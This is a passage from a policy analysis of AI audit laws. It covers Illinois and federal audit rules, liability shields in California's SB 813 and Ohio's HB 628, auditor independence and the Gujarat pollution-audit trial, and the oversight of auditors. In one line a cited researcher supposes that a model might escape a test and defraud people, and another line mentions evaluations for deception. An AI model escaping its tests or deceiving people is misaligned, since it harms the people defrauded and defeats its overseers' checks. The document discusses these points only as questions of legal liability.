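A company can pass a compliance audit by promising little. Illinois lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer largely decides how strict to be. If the developer promises only to "consider" outside testing, an auditor may have to report that it complied.

Supporters of the federal proposals answer that IVOs would judge results as well as promises. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares the Great American AI Act's checks to crash tests. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, adds that the FRONTIER Act would let competing IVOs improve their methods and let the government revoke the license of any IVO whose work proved unreliable. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers this flexibility to writing detailed technical standards into law.

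This addresses the complaint about outdated checklists better than the one about weak audits. Under the July version, an IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could disagree, and a developer would have reason to hire the more lenient one. The threat of losing a license would deter leniency only if the government could independently tell when an IVO was wrong.

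### State and federal rules

AI developers would prefer to avoid separate audits for Illinois, other states and the federal government. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. Obernolte's office argues for a single national standard. The June draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

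Members of both parties opposed this. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter". The July version was narrower, and a policy director at AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, praised that change and the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the July version would still have stopped states from imposing new auditing duties, and its official summary listed the Illinois act as one of its targets.

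Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has not passed anything to replace them. Pritzker made this argument when signing the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. In a September letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked senators to require independent audits and let states go further. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has the letter on its website.

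Illinois already has a way to avoid duplicate audits. The Illinois General Assembly told the state's emergency management agency to identify federal rules that are at least roughly as strict as its own act, including on independent audits. A developer could then declare that it would follow those rules instead, and breaking them would also violate the Illinois act. The Illinois audit requirement would stay in force until an adequate federal one exists.

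## Legal protection for companies that pass an audit

Illinois uses penalties to make large AI developers hire auditors. A legislature could instead leave audits voluntary and reward companies that pass them, for example with a liability shield that makes it harder for injured people to sue. California considered a liability shield in 2025 but dropped it before passing Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) in 2026. Ohio lawmakers have proposed a stronger one.

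Debates about the shield often use the word "immunity", as do proposals to protect auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, described the bill as providing "civil immunity", and Axios' *Bill spotlight* described the idea as "some legal immunity". Both meant immunity for AI companies. Immunity for auditors would stop the audited company from suing the auditor, while a shield would stop an injured person from suing the company, or make such a lawsuit harder to win. The law California eventually passed does not protect auditors from lawsuits.

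### How California weakened and then dropped the shield

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, helped develop the idea. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that government-authorized private bodies certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits (claims for injury or loss) over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813.

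State Senator Jerry McNerney's version of March 2025 went further than Ball's proposal. The state attorney general would choose private certifiers, and their certification of an AI product would be an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defense would cover both misuse and the product's own failures, and it would protect the developer and companies that used the product.

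To illustrate the problem, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a hypothetical company that buys a certified self-driving application, notices serious safety issues and puts the cars on public streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and estimated that only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported the bill. Consumer Attorneys of California, along with children's and technology policy groups, objected that injured people would lose their claims. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed the bill too, even though it would have shielded AI companies. The Chamber found the bill's terms unclear, and both groups thought industry would have too little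 say in the certifying bodies.

In response to the committee's concerns, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an injured person could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This gave developers much weaker protection than the defense. Someone who sues for negligence already has to show that the defendant was careless, so the presumption might have changed few verdicts.

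The bill stalled that year. In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that a new version would change the type of legal protection. The January 2026 version included no legal protection, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) gives no reason for the deletion, but the most likely one is opposition from consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers. They were still listed as opponents later that month, but by July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed only business groups. McNerney had also made other changes by then, so removing the shield may not fully explain the change in opponents. TechNet complained in January that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

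Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported the final law, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed it, arguing that a California-specific system could add to regulatory fragmentation.

### What an audit counts for in a California court

In July 2026, the Assembly committee added a clause that became part of section 8898.4 of the state's Government Code. In lawsuits over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system, the clause makes an audit that followed one of the standards the state has identified "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

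A developer can therefore offer an audit as evidence that it was careful, and the judge or jury can decide how much the audit proves. The injured person doesn't have to overcome a presumption that the developer was careful. Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed sound safety standards, so this rule probably changes little.

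The clause refers to having an audit, not passing one, so a company that ignored its auditor's warnings could still tell the court it had been audited. The injured person would then need the report to show what the auditor had found, but Section 8898.4 does not say whether they can get it. If they do, a warning about the defect that hurt them could be strong evidence against the company, so some companies might avoid audits.

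Under Section 8898.4, failing to meet one of the standards also does not by itself make a company liable. The section does not require any company to have an audit or hire a state-designated IVO. The state has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, so courts may have few qualifying audits to consider before then.

### Arguments for and against a shield

Supporters of a legal shield argue that companies need a reason to volunteer for a demanding audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reason enough. A coalition of children's and technology policy groups said lawmakers could require companies to accept regulation. Illinois has since done this for the largest developers, which weakens the case for offering them a shield. A shield could still give smaller companies that audit laws do not cover a reason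 to volunteer.

Ball also argues that expert certifiers would set better standards than the courts. Judges and juries usually lack expertise in AI, and the standards they set would depend on the particular facts of the cases that reached trial. Freedman added that certified products would carry less risk than the industry standard. If so, certification would be a fair substitute for proof that a developer had taken reasonable care.

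Consumer Attorneys of California replied that a developer could already point to its compliance with good standards, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards were bad. This is a persuasive argument against a complete shield from liability. Courts' lack of expertise is a reason for them to give weight to a good audit, but not to ignore evidence that the auditor missed something.

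Standards may also fall behind the technology. The Judiciary Committee warned that no certification process could anticipate every risk from complex systems that keep changing. Fathom responds that independent experts can update standards faster than legislators can. The 2025 bill also let the attorney general remove a certifier whose methods had become obsolete. But a developer's protection depended on whether its product was certified when the injury happened, so the developer could have kept that protection until someone noticed that the standards were out of date.

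The argument about investment is that unpredictable liability is expensive for companies. Ball notes that in the 1980s it made it hard for makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment to afford or even find insurance. AI developers could face a similar problem because people can misuse a general-purpose model in many ways, and victims have an incentive to sue the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault. By comparison, Ball notes, fraud victims cannot sue a phone company just because a criminal used its lines.

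That comparison supports protecting companies from claims over customers' misuse, but not from claims over a product's own failures. Ball accepts that OpenAI should probably face liability if one of its models escaped a test and defrauded people. The March 2025 version of SB 813 did not distinguish between misuse and failure. The later presumption might not have provided much certainty, since the California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned that it could make court proceedings more complex.

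A liability shield also shifts losses to the people who get hurt. Ball argues that lawsuits compensate victims inefficiently, with only about half the money going to them, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine injury program. But that program has a fund that pays people without requiring them to win a lawsuit, while SB 813 would have limited lawsuits without creating a fund. Combining a shield with guaranteed compensation would answer much of this objection, but the compensation would need a source of funding.

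### How a shield can change a developer's decision

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that checks drug doses. For $2 million, the company could add a second check that catches most errors. Without the second check, there is a 10% chance that errors will cause $50 million in harm, for an expected loss of $5 million. The second check would cut the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $1 million. It is worth adding because it would prevent an expected $4 million in harm and cost only $2 million.

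Suppose the system already has a certificate, and the certifier did not require the second check. The company's cheapest choice depends on the liability rule. Under full liability, the company pays for all the harm. Under the presumption, patients can win only if the company skipped the check, and even then only sometimes. These invented figures leave out legal fees and reputational damage.

| Liability rule | Expected cost without the second check | Expected cost with it | Cheaper choice |
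|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $5 million | $3 million | Add it |
| Complete shield | $0 | $2 million | Skip it |
| Presumption that patients overcome 30% of the time | $1.5 million | $2 million | Skip it |
| Presumption that patients overcome 60% of the time | $3 million | $2 million | Add it |

The presumption gives the company enough reason to add the check only if patients can overcome it more than 40% of the time. The wording of the presumption is therefore important, because it determines how much evidence patients need to overcome it.

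A complete shield could still improve safety if the certifier required the second check. The company would then spend $2 million to qualify for the shield, which is less than the $3 million it would expect to pay under full liability. Supporters want the system to work this way, but it depends on the certifier requiring the right precautions.

### Why a shield makes independence more important

Suppose the company can choose between a strict certifier that requires the second check and a lenient one that does not. Under full liability, choosing the lenient certifier saves the company nothing, because adding the check costs less than paying for the extra losses. If passing the audit shields it from all liability, choosing the lenient certifier saves it $2 million, while patients' expected losses rise from $1 million to $5 million.

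The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business could start a "race to the bottom". The 2025 bill tried to prevent this by letting the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if it lost its independence or if a product it had certified caused significant harm. But the certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the committee doubted that the attorney general could monitor them continuously. Revocation after an accident would not help the people already hurt. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* cautioned lawmakers against deciding too early who should certify companies.

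A shield could also make an honest certifier more vulnerable to retaliation. Withdrawing a certificate would immediately expose the developer to liability for future injuries, so the developer would have more reason to threaten the certifier with a lawsuit. A legislature that creates a shield therefore has a stronger reason to protect certifiers from developers' claims.

### Ohio's stronger version

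Ohio's House Bill 628, which Representative Ty Mathews introduced in December 2025, would protect both AI developers and companies that deploy their AI. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), they would receive a presumption against liability if a licensed independent verification organization had verified the product and the injury came from a risk that the verification covered. This protection is narrower than California's original defense, under which a certificate could block claims over risks the certifier had never examined.

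But the Ohio presumption would be much harder to overcome than the one California considered. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require, that the company's misconduct had caused the injury. The misconduct would also have to be on the bill's list:

- intentional, willful or reckless misconduct;
- misleading the IVO to obtain verification;
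- breaking a promise to the IVO or a condition of the verification;
- failing to tell the IVO about new risks or other required information;
- failing to make corrections the IVO ordered.

Under the Ohio bill, a company does not lose its protection for ordinary carelessness. In the drug-dose example, a company that was honest with its IVO and followed its instructions could skip the second check and still keep its protection, unless the decision was reckless. The bill rightly removes protection from companies that deceive their IVO, but it relies on the IVO to notice when an honest company is not careful enough.

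The attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's license if a verified product caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the bill allows a chance to fix the problem in some cases. The threat of revocation could make IVOs stricter, but could also discourage them from verifying products with serious risks.

Fathom testified in favor of Ohio House Bill 628, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. The bill was still in a House committee as of May 2026, according to the House's *House Bill 628*. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expected the bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term.

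TechNet also cited a pilot program in Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 as a similar framework, but did not mention any legal protection there for companies that pass an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also mentioned no such protection when it described the audit rules in the draft federal Great American AI Act. The draft would make audits mandatory for the largest developers, so it would not need to offer protection to attract them.

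## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A liability shield makes a lenient auditor more valuable to a company. Even without a shield, a company can have reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because a critical report can delay a product, alarm investors or lead to a penalty. If the company also chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports honestly may lose the client.

### Ways an auditor can depend on a company

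An auditor's independence depends on several arrangements:

- selection: who chooses the auditor and who can replace it;
- payment: who pays and whether the amount can depend on the result;
- other business: whether the auditor also sells the company consulting or other services, or hopes to;
- tenure: how long the auditor works with the same company;
- scope: who decides what the auditor examines.

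Even an unpaid auditor may depend on the company for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI evaluators need companies' cooperation to test future models, which may implicitly pressure them to soften their findings. METR, for example, took no payment for investigating OpenAI's agents but still considered how its report might affect future invitations.

Legal protection does little to reduce this dependence. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the client for five more years. The firm finds a serious flaw and thinks reporting it would carry a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $4 million and a 50% chance of losing the client. Immunity from lawsuits would remove an expected cost of $200,000 but leave one of $2.5 million, so the firm would still have a strong reason to soften its report. Immunity would matter more if the developer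 could not choose or dismiss its auditor, because a lawsuit would then be one of the developer's few remaining ways to put pressure on the firm.

Uninvited researchers avoid most of these problems because they choose their own subjects and do not need the company's business. Their funders may still have an interest in the result, which is one reason the EU's Digital Services Act makes vetted researchers disclose their funding.

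### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on how these arrangements affect auditors comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where most of the factories studied made textiles. Since 1996, factories there that are likely to cause heavy pollution have had to be audited every year. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured pollution in wastewater and chimney emissions, and reported to the factory and the state pollution board. The rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

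The audits were unreliable despite these safeguards. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the pollution board over two years. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized factories that needed this type of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 factories, chosen at random, under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

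- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

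Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in chimney smoke), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings.

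Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. The clearest improvement was in water pollution. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell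 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest factories made most of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over 10 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits therefore seem to have changed factories' behavior mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

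The researchers estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive".

### Which part of the new system worked

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The new system did more than attract honest auditors. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one.

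The accuracy bonus probably helped. Reported pollution under the new system jumped when the bonus began, at the start of the second year. The researchers did not randomize that timing, so something else could have caused the jump. The bonus also cannot explain the whole effect, because auditors under the new system had reported higher pollution since the start of the first year. That earlier difference must have come from the random assignment, the flat fee, the re-checks or some combination.

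Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even if a central fund paid the fees. Without re-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If the fee were too low, an honest auditor could not afford to take the measurements. Raji and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when the audited company does not pay, but the trial does not show that a central fund would work by itself.

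Re-checking would also be harder for many AI audits than it was for pollution readings. A second team could repeat a test of a chatbot's salary advice if the company had kept the same model version and the first team had kept its prompts. But two competent teams might disagree about whether a company's safeguards against a cyberattack are adequate, and a regulator could not easily pay a bonus for accuracy without knowing which team was right.

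### Evidence from other industries

Car emissions tests show how customers' choices can reward leniency. According to Raji and colleagues, owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick lenient ones and are significantly less likely to return to a testing station that fails their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services are also more likely to pass cars that do not meet the standards.

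Selling other services has caused similar problems in finance. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues also describe a 2014 study in which financial auditors did worse work for clients that seemed willing to buy other services from them later. If the hope of future business can affect an audit, banning auditors from selling both services at the same time may not be enough. However, another study found that opportunities to sell other services did not reduce the quality of independent experts' reports for companies facing takeovers.

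Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison of payment arrangements. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect if fees affected the ratings.

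Some economists hope that auditors will stay honest to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, and they think reputation matters more in markets with only a few large firms. But they add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without regulation. A good reputation among investors or the public also does little to help an auditor whose clients want leniency.

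### Whether to rotate auditors

Long relationships can make auditors more lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. The evidence for requiring companies to change auditors regularly is mixed.

American law requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to rotate. One study found few benefits from this rotation, though companies corrected their published accounts more often in the first two years after a new partner took over. This suggests that new partners sometimes notice errors their predecessors missed. In Gujarat, a three-year limit on how long an auditor could serve the same factory did not prevent widespread false reporting, perhaps because each new auditor still needed factories' business.

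Rotating auditors also wastes what they have learned about a company. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor might need significant time just to understand the data systems behind housing advertisements on a large platform. An auditor of an AI developer would have to learn how the company trains, tests and monitors several models, and a new auditor each year would have to repeat much of that work. Food safety inspections involve a similar trade-off, because frequent contact can improve inspectors' expertise but also expose them to social pressure and bribery.

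Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complex. A fixed term of several years could work well if the company could neither end it early nor renew it. The auditor would have time to learn about the company and wouldn't need to please it to keep the job.

### The HireVue and pymetrics audits

Two audits of AI hiring tools show how a company's control over the scope can weaken an audit even if the auditor reports honestly.

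HireVue controlled the scope of ORCAA's audit, which covered only one assessment, so the findings could not show that HireVue's products in general were fair. HireVue also released the results through its own public relations channels, according to Raji and colleagues. Readers therefore relied on HireVue to explain what the narrow audit meant.

The academics who audited pymetrics had more freedom to publish but called their work a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped frame the questions. Cooperation can help because a company's engineers know how its software works, but it also lets the company steer the audit toward questions it expects to answer well. Publishing the full method does not solve this problem, because auditors can use a sound method on the wrong question.

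A law could fix a minimum scope and let the auditor add to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their own criteria for success and change the scope if they discover something important. Under such a law, HireVue's auditor could have tested other assessments, and METR could have looked beyond its seven agreed questions about OpenAI's agents. Companies would need some protection from endless investigations, and an independent arbitrator could settle disputes over scope.

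### Safeguards when the company pays

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors but bans financial interests between the two and fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent an auditor from owning the developer's shares or earning a bonus for a favorable report, though they do not stop a developer from switching auditors after an unfavorable one.

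The audit clause also sets no limit on how many years an auditor can serve or how much of its revenue can come from one developer. It does not expressly ban the auditor from selling consulting services to the developer. The requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" might fill some of these gaps, but auditors and developers could disagree about which standards apply.

Brundage and colleagues propose additional safeguards, including limits on other services and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often consider a client too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned the same amount from every client would need at least seven to keep each one below 15%. Few companies build the most capable AI, so an auditor might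 also have to work for smaller AI companies, or the limit might have to be higher.

The shortage of experts also makes it hard to find auditors without shares in the companies they audit. Many people who understand advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would therefore ban only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the audited company, and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, but a shareholder could still perform the most important test. A team member who holds no shares could reduce that risk by repeating the test.

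### Other ways to pay

Changing who pays could reduce the need for some of these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues list four possible sources of payment, which could be combined.

| Who would pay | Possible advantage | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore harm that their policies do not cover |
| A fund run by a regulator | The auditor does not need the company's approval to get paid | The regulator may be slow or face political pressure |
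| Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work | They want to know whether a product is reliable | They may care less about harm to other people |
| The AI industry, through a levy | A small charge could fund many more audits | An industry body running the fund might favor lenient auditors |

Brundage and colleagues give particular attention to insurers and regulators but recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers' incentives would also depend on the law. If a liability shield led to fewer successful lawsuits, insurers would pay fewer claims and have less reason to fund a thorough audit.

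Brundage and colleagues called for progress toward other payment models by the end of 2026. Instead, six large technology companies have made a nonbinding promise to hire auditors by December 31.

A company can pay for an audit without controlling the auditor. Gujarat adopted a version of the trial's system across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, factories pay a fixed fee, but software assigns their auditors at random, so neither the factories nor officials can choose who audits a particular factory. An AI regulator could similarly charge each developer a set fee and assign the auditor itself. This would avoid using taxpayers' money and remove the main reward for leniency.

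### Problems with assigning auditors

Setting up such a system can take years. Gujarat's pollution board approved the changes in 2012 but did not implement them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. A delay that long would be serious in AI, where a model can become outdated within months. Once the system exists, however, assigning an auditor can be quick, and a regulator could do it before a developer finishes a model.

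A regulator could also come under the influence of the industry or the government. India's 2025 national Environment Audit Rules illustrate this risk. The rules provide for auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from projects on which they or their firms have consulted, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But companies can still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the rules leave payment to later guidelines, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports. Debadityo Sinha of the legal research group Vidhi told Mongabay India that the agency overseeing auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" if it lacked independence.

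If an auditor and a government official reach different conclusions under the Indian rules, the official's report prevails, according to LiveLaw's *Green Audits*. The government must record its reasons and get a senior official's approval. This rule lets officials correct a bad audit, but it could also let them suppress a good one. Assigning auditors at random would not prevent that, because officials would intervene after the audit was finished.

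Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of these organizations focus on one subject, such as biological risks or deception, so a purely random choice could give a developer an auditor without the right expertise. A regulator could identify the organizations qualified for each part of an audit and then choose among them at random. If only one organization qualified, the regulator could still prevent the developer from replacing it with a more lenient one.

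## Licensing, supervising and disciplining auditors

A regulator that assigns auditors needs to know which organizations can do the work and needs a way to drop those that do it badly. Most proposals to give auditors access to a company's records or protection from its lawsuits therefore set conditions. The auditor must follow professional standards and let someone inspect its work, and it can lose its status for misconduct.

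Supervision could also protect auditors that hold themselves to high standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that strict independence rules can put a firm's business at risk, because its competitors are free to make their audits easy to pass.

### Accreditation and licensing

Accreditation shows clients and regulators that an auditor meets a professional or official body's standards, but auditors may still be allowed to work without it. Licensing makes it illegal to audit without approval.

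Raji and colleagues found strong support for training, common standards and accreditation. Better-trained teams of supply chain auditors found significantly more violations. In another study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomized trial showed that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Accreditation also makes it possible to penalize auditors. The FDA, for example, may withdraw it from a food auditor that refuses to hand over records or that certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness.

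The evidence for licensing is weaker. Several studies found that tightening or loosening licensing rules for accountants made no meaningful difference to their quality. Stricter rules for dentists did not improve patients' average results, and studies of teachers were mixed. These findings suggest that stricter entry requirements alone would not produce better AI audits. They do not show that licensing achieves nothing, because most of the research compares stricter rules with looser ones.

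Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to licensing, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of services while demand for AI audits is likely to grow. They also doubt that governments will soon have the staff to inspect AI systems themselves, and note that regulators can still oversee accredited auditors.

Either system needs standards to enforce. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing how the parts of AI systems work together, found that over half of the documents it covered did not specify a role for the auditor. However, Raji and colleagues cite accounting research in which overly detailed standards encouraged auditors to check boxes instead of using their judgment.

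### How the PCAOB supervises financial auditors

Before 2002, American accountants largely policed themselves. After Enron collapsed and its auditor's failures became public, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board sets auditing standards, inspects firms' work and disciplines violators. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and must approve its rules and budget.

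Firms that audit more than 100 listed companies face an inspection every year, and smaller firms face one at least every three years. Inspectors select particular audits and examine the auditors' working papers, so they can find a poor audit even if nobody has complained.

The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to improve, but clients may not learn about a weakness until much later, if at all.

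Raji and colleagues describe two studies of the inspections. One found that inspections improved audit quality by prompting lower-quality auditors to leave the market. The other found that auditors the board was allowed to inspect did better work than those it was not, who typically audited foreign companies. Those auditors may differ in other ways, so the second comparison is less convincing alone, but the two findings support each other.

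Accounting had many firms to replace the ones that left, but if AI regulators' inspections drove out even a few of the organizations that can test advanced AI, some audits might have no qualified auditor.

### Proposals for an AI oversight board

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would set standards, inspect audits, accredit auditors and revoke their accreditation. For serious violations, it could also impose fines or refer cases to other authorities. The government would have final approval over its standards, but the body could offer higher salaries than the government does and so compete with AI companies for staff.

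One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion, similar to the re-checks in Gujarat.

Much of the body's board would come from outside the AI industry and the auditing profession, to keep either from controlling the body. Several governments could appoint and remove members, which would make it harder for one government to control the body but could also slow its decisions.

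Brundage and colleagues accept that such a body could take years to create. In the meantime, they want AI companies, insurers and philanthropists to fund public assessments of audit quality, at least quarterly. AI companies that pay for these assessments would have an interest in the results, so this arrangement would need safeguards.

They also propose tiers of accreditation. Everyone accredited would have to understand AI systems, audit methods and ethics, while specialists could earn endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit team.

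### Which audits a government should do itself

An oversight board is meant for a system in which private auditors do most of the auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine audit systems, mostly American, to decide when a public body should do the auditing instead. It divides an audit into developing the method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

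Stein and colleagues recommend a decision in three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the evidence is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that it appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could acquire them. A large volume of less sensitive audits favors private firms.
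3. Choose the type of auditor whose independence and resources fit those answers.

Under this approach, for example, government officials or experts they appoint should test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm could be catastrophic and a thorough test may need access to the model's internals and produce dangerous information. Private auditors under public supervision could check whether the company followed its own safety procedures, or run standard tests that need only black-box access.

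The study describes how governments divide the work, but does not measure whether the division makes anyone safer. Its staffing estimates are also rough. Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. They based this estimate partly on scaling other agencies' staff to an American AI industry worth $25 billion, a figure now badly out of date. They acknowledge that an industry's size may be a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

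### California's designated auditors

California enacted SB 813 alongside a second law on AI auditors. Neither requires a company to have an audit, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

SB 813 lets auditors seek designation as IVOs, which works more like accreditation than licensing. The state's Government Operations Agency sets the criteria. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the agency must at least consider whether an applicant:

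- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable methods for doing so;
- has people with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the companies it assesses.

An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Applicants must also tell the agency which benchmarks and methods they propose to use.

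The agency must develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. The procedures must take account of failures to follow standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law does not say how serious a failure must be or promise the IVO a hearing, so the IVO's protection against unfair removal depends largely on the procedures the agency writes.

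Each IVO must report every year on its standards and methods, and on any changes in governance or funding that could affect its independence. The law does not require routine inspections of IVOs' audits, so an IVO could submit a satisfactory report even if it applied its stated methods badly.

An earlier version of the bill was closer to the PCAOB model. Under it, a seven-member commission would have written one set of standards for legal compliance and another for advanced safety, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law drops the commission and requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more expertise but also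 gives the industry a direct say in the rules for its own auditors.

### California's register of auditors

Assembly Bill 1405 applies to more auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

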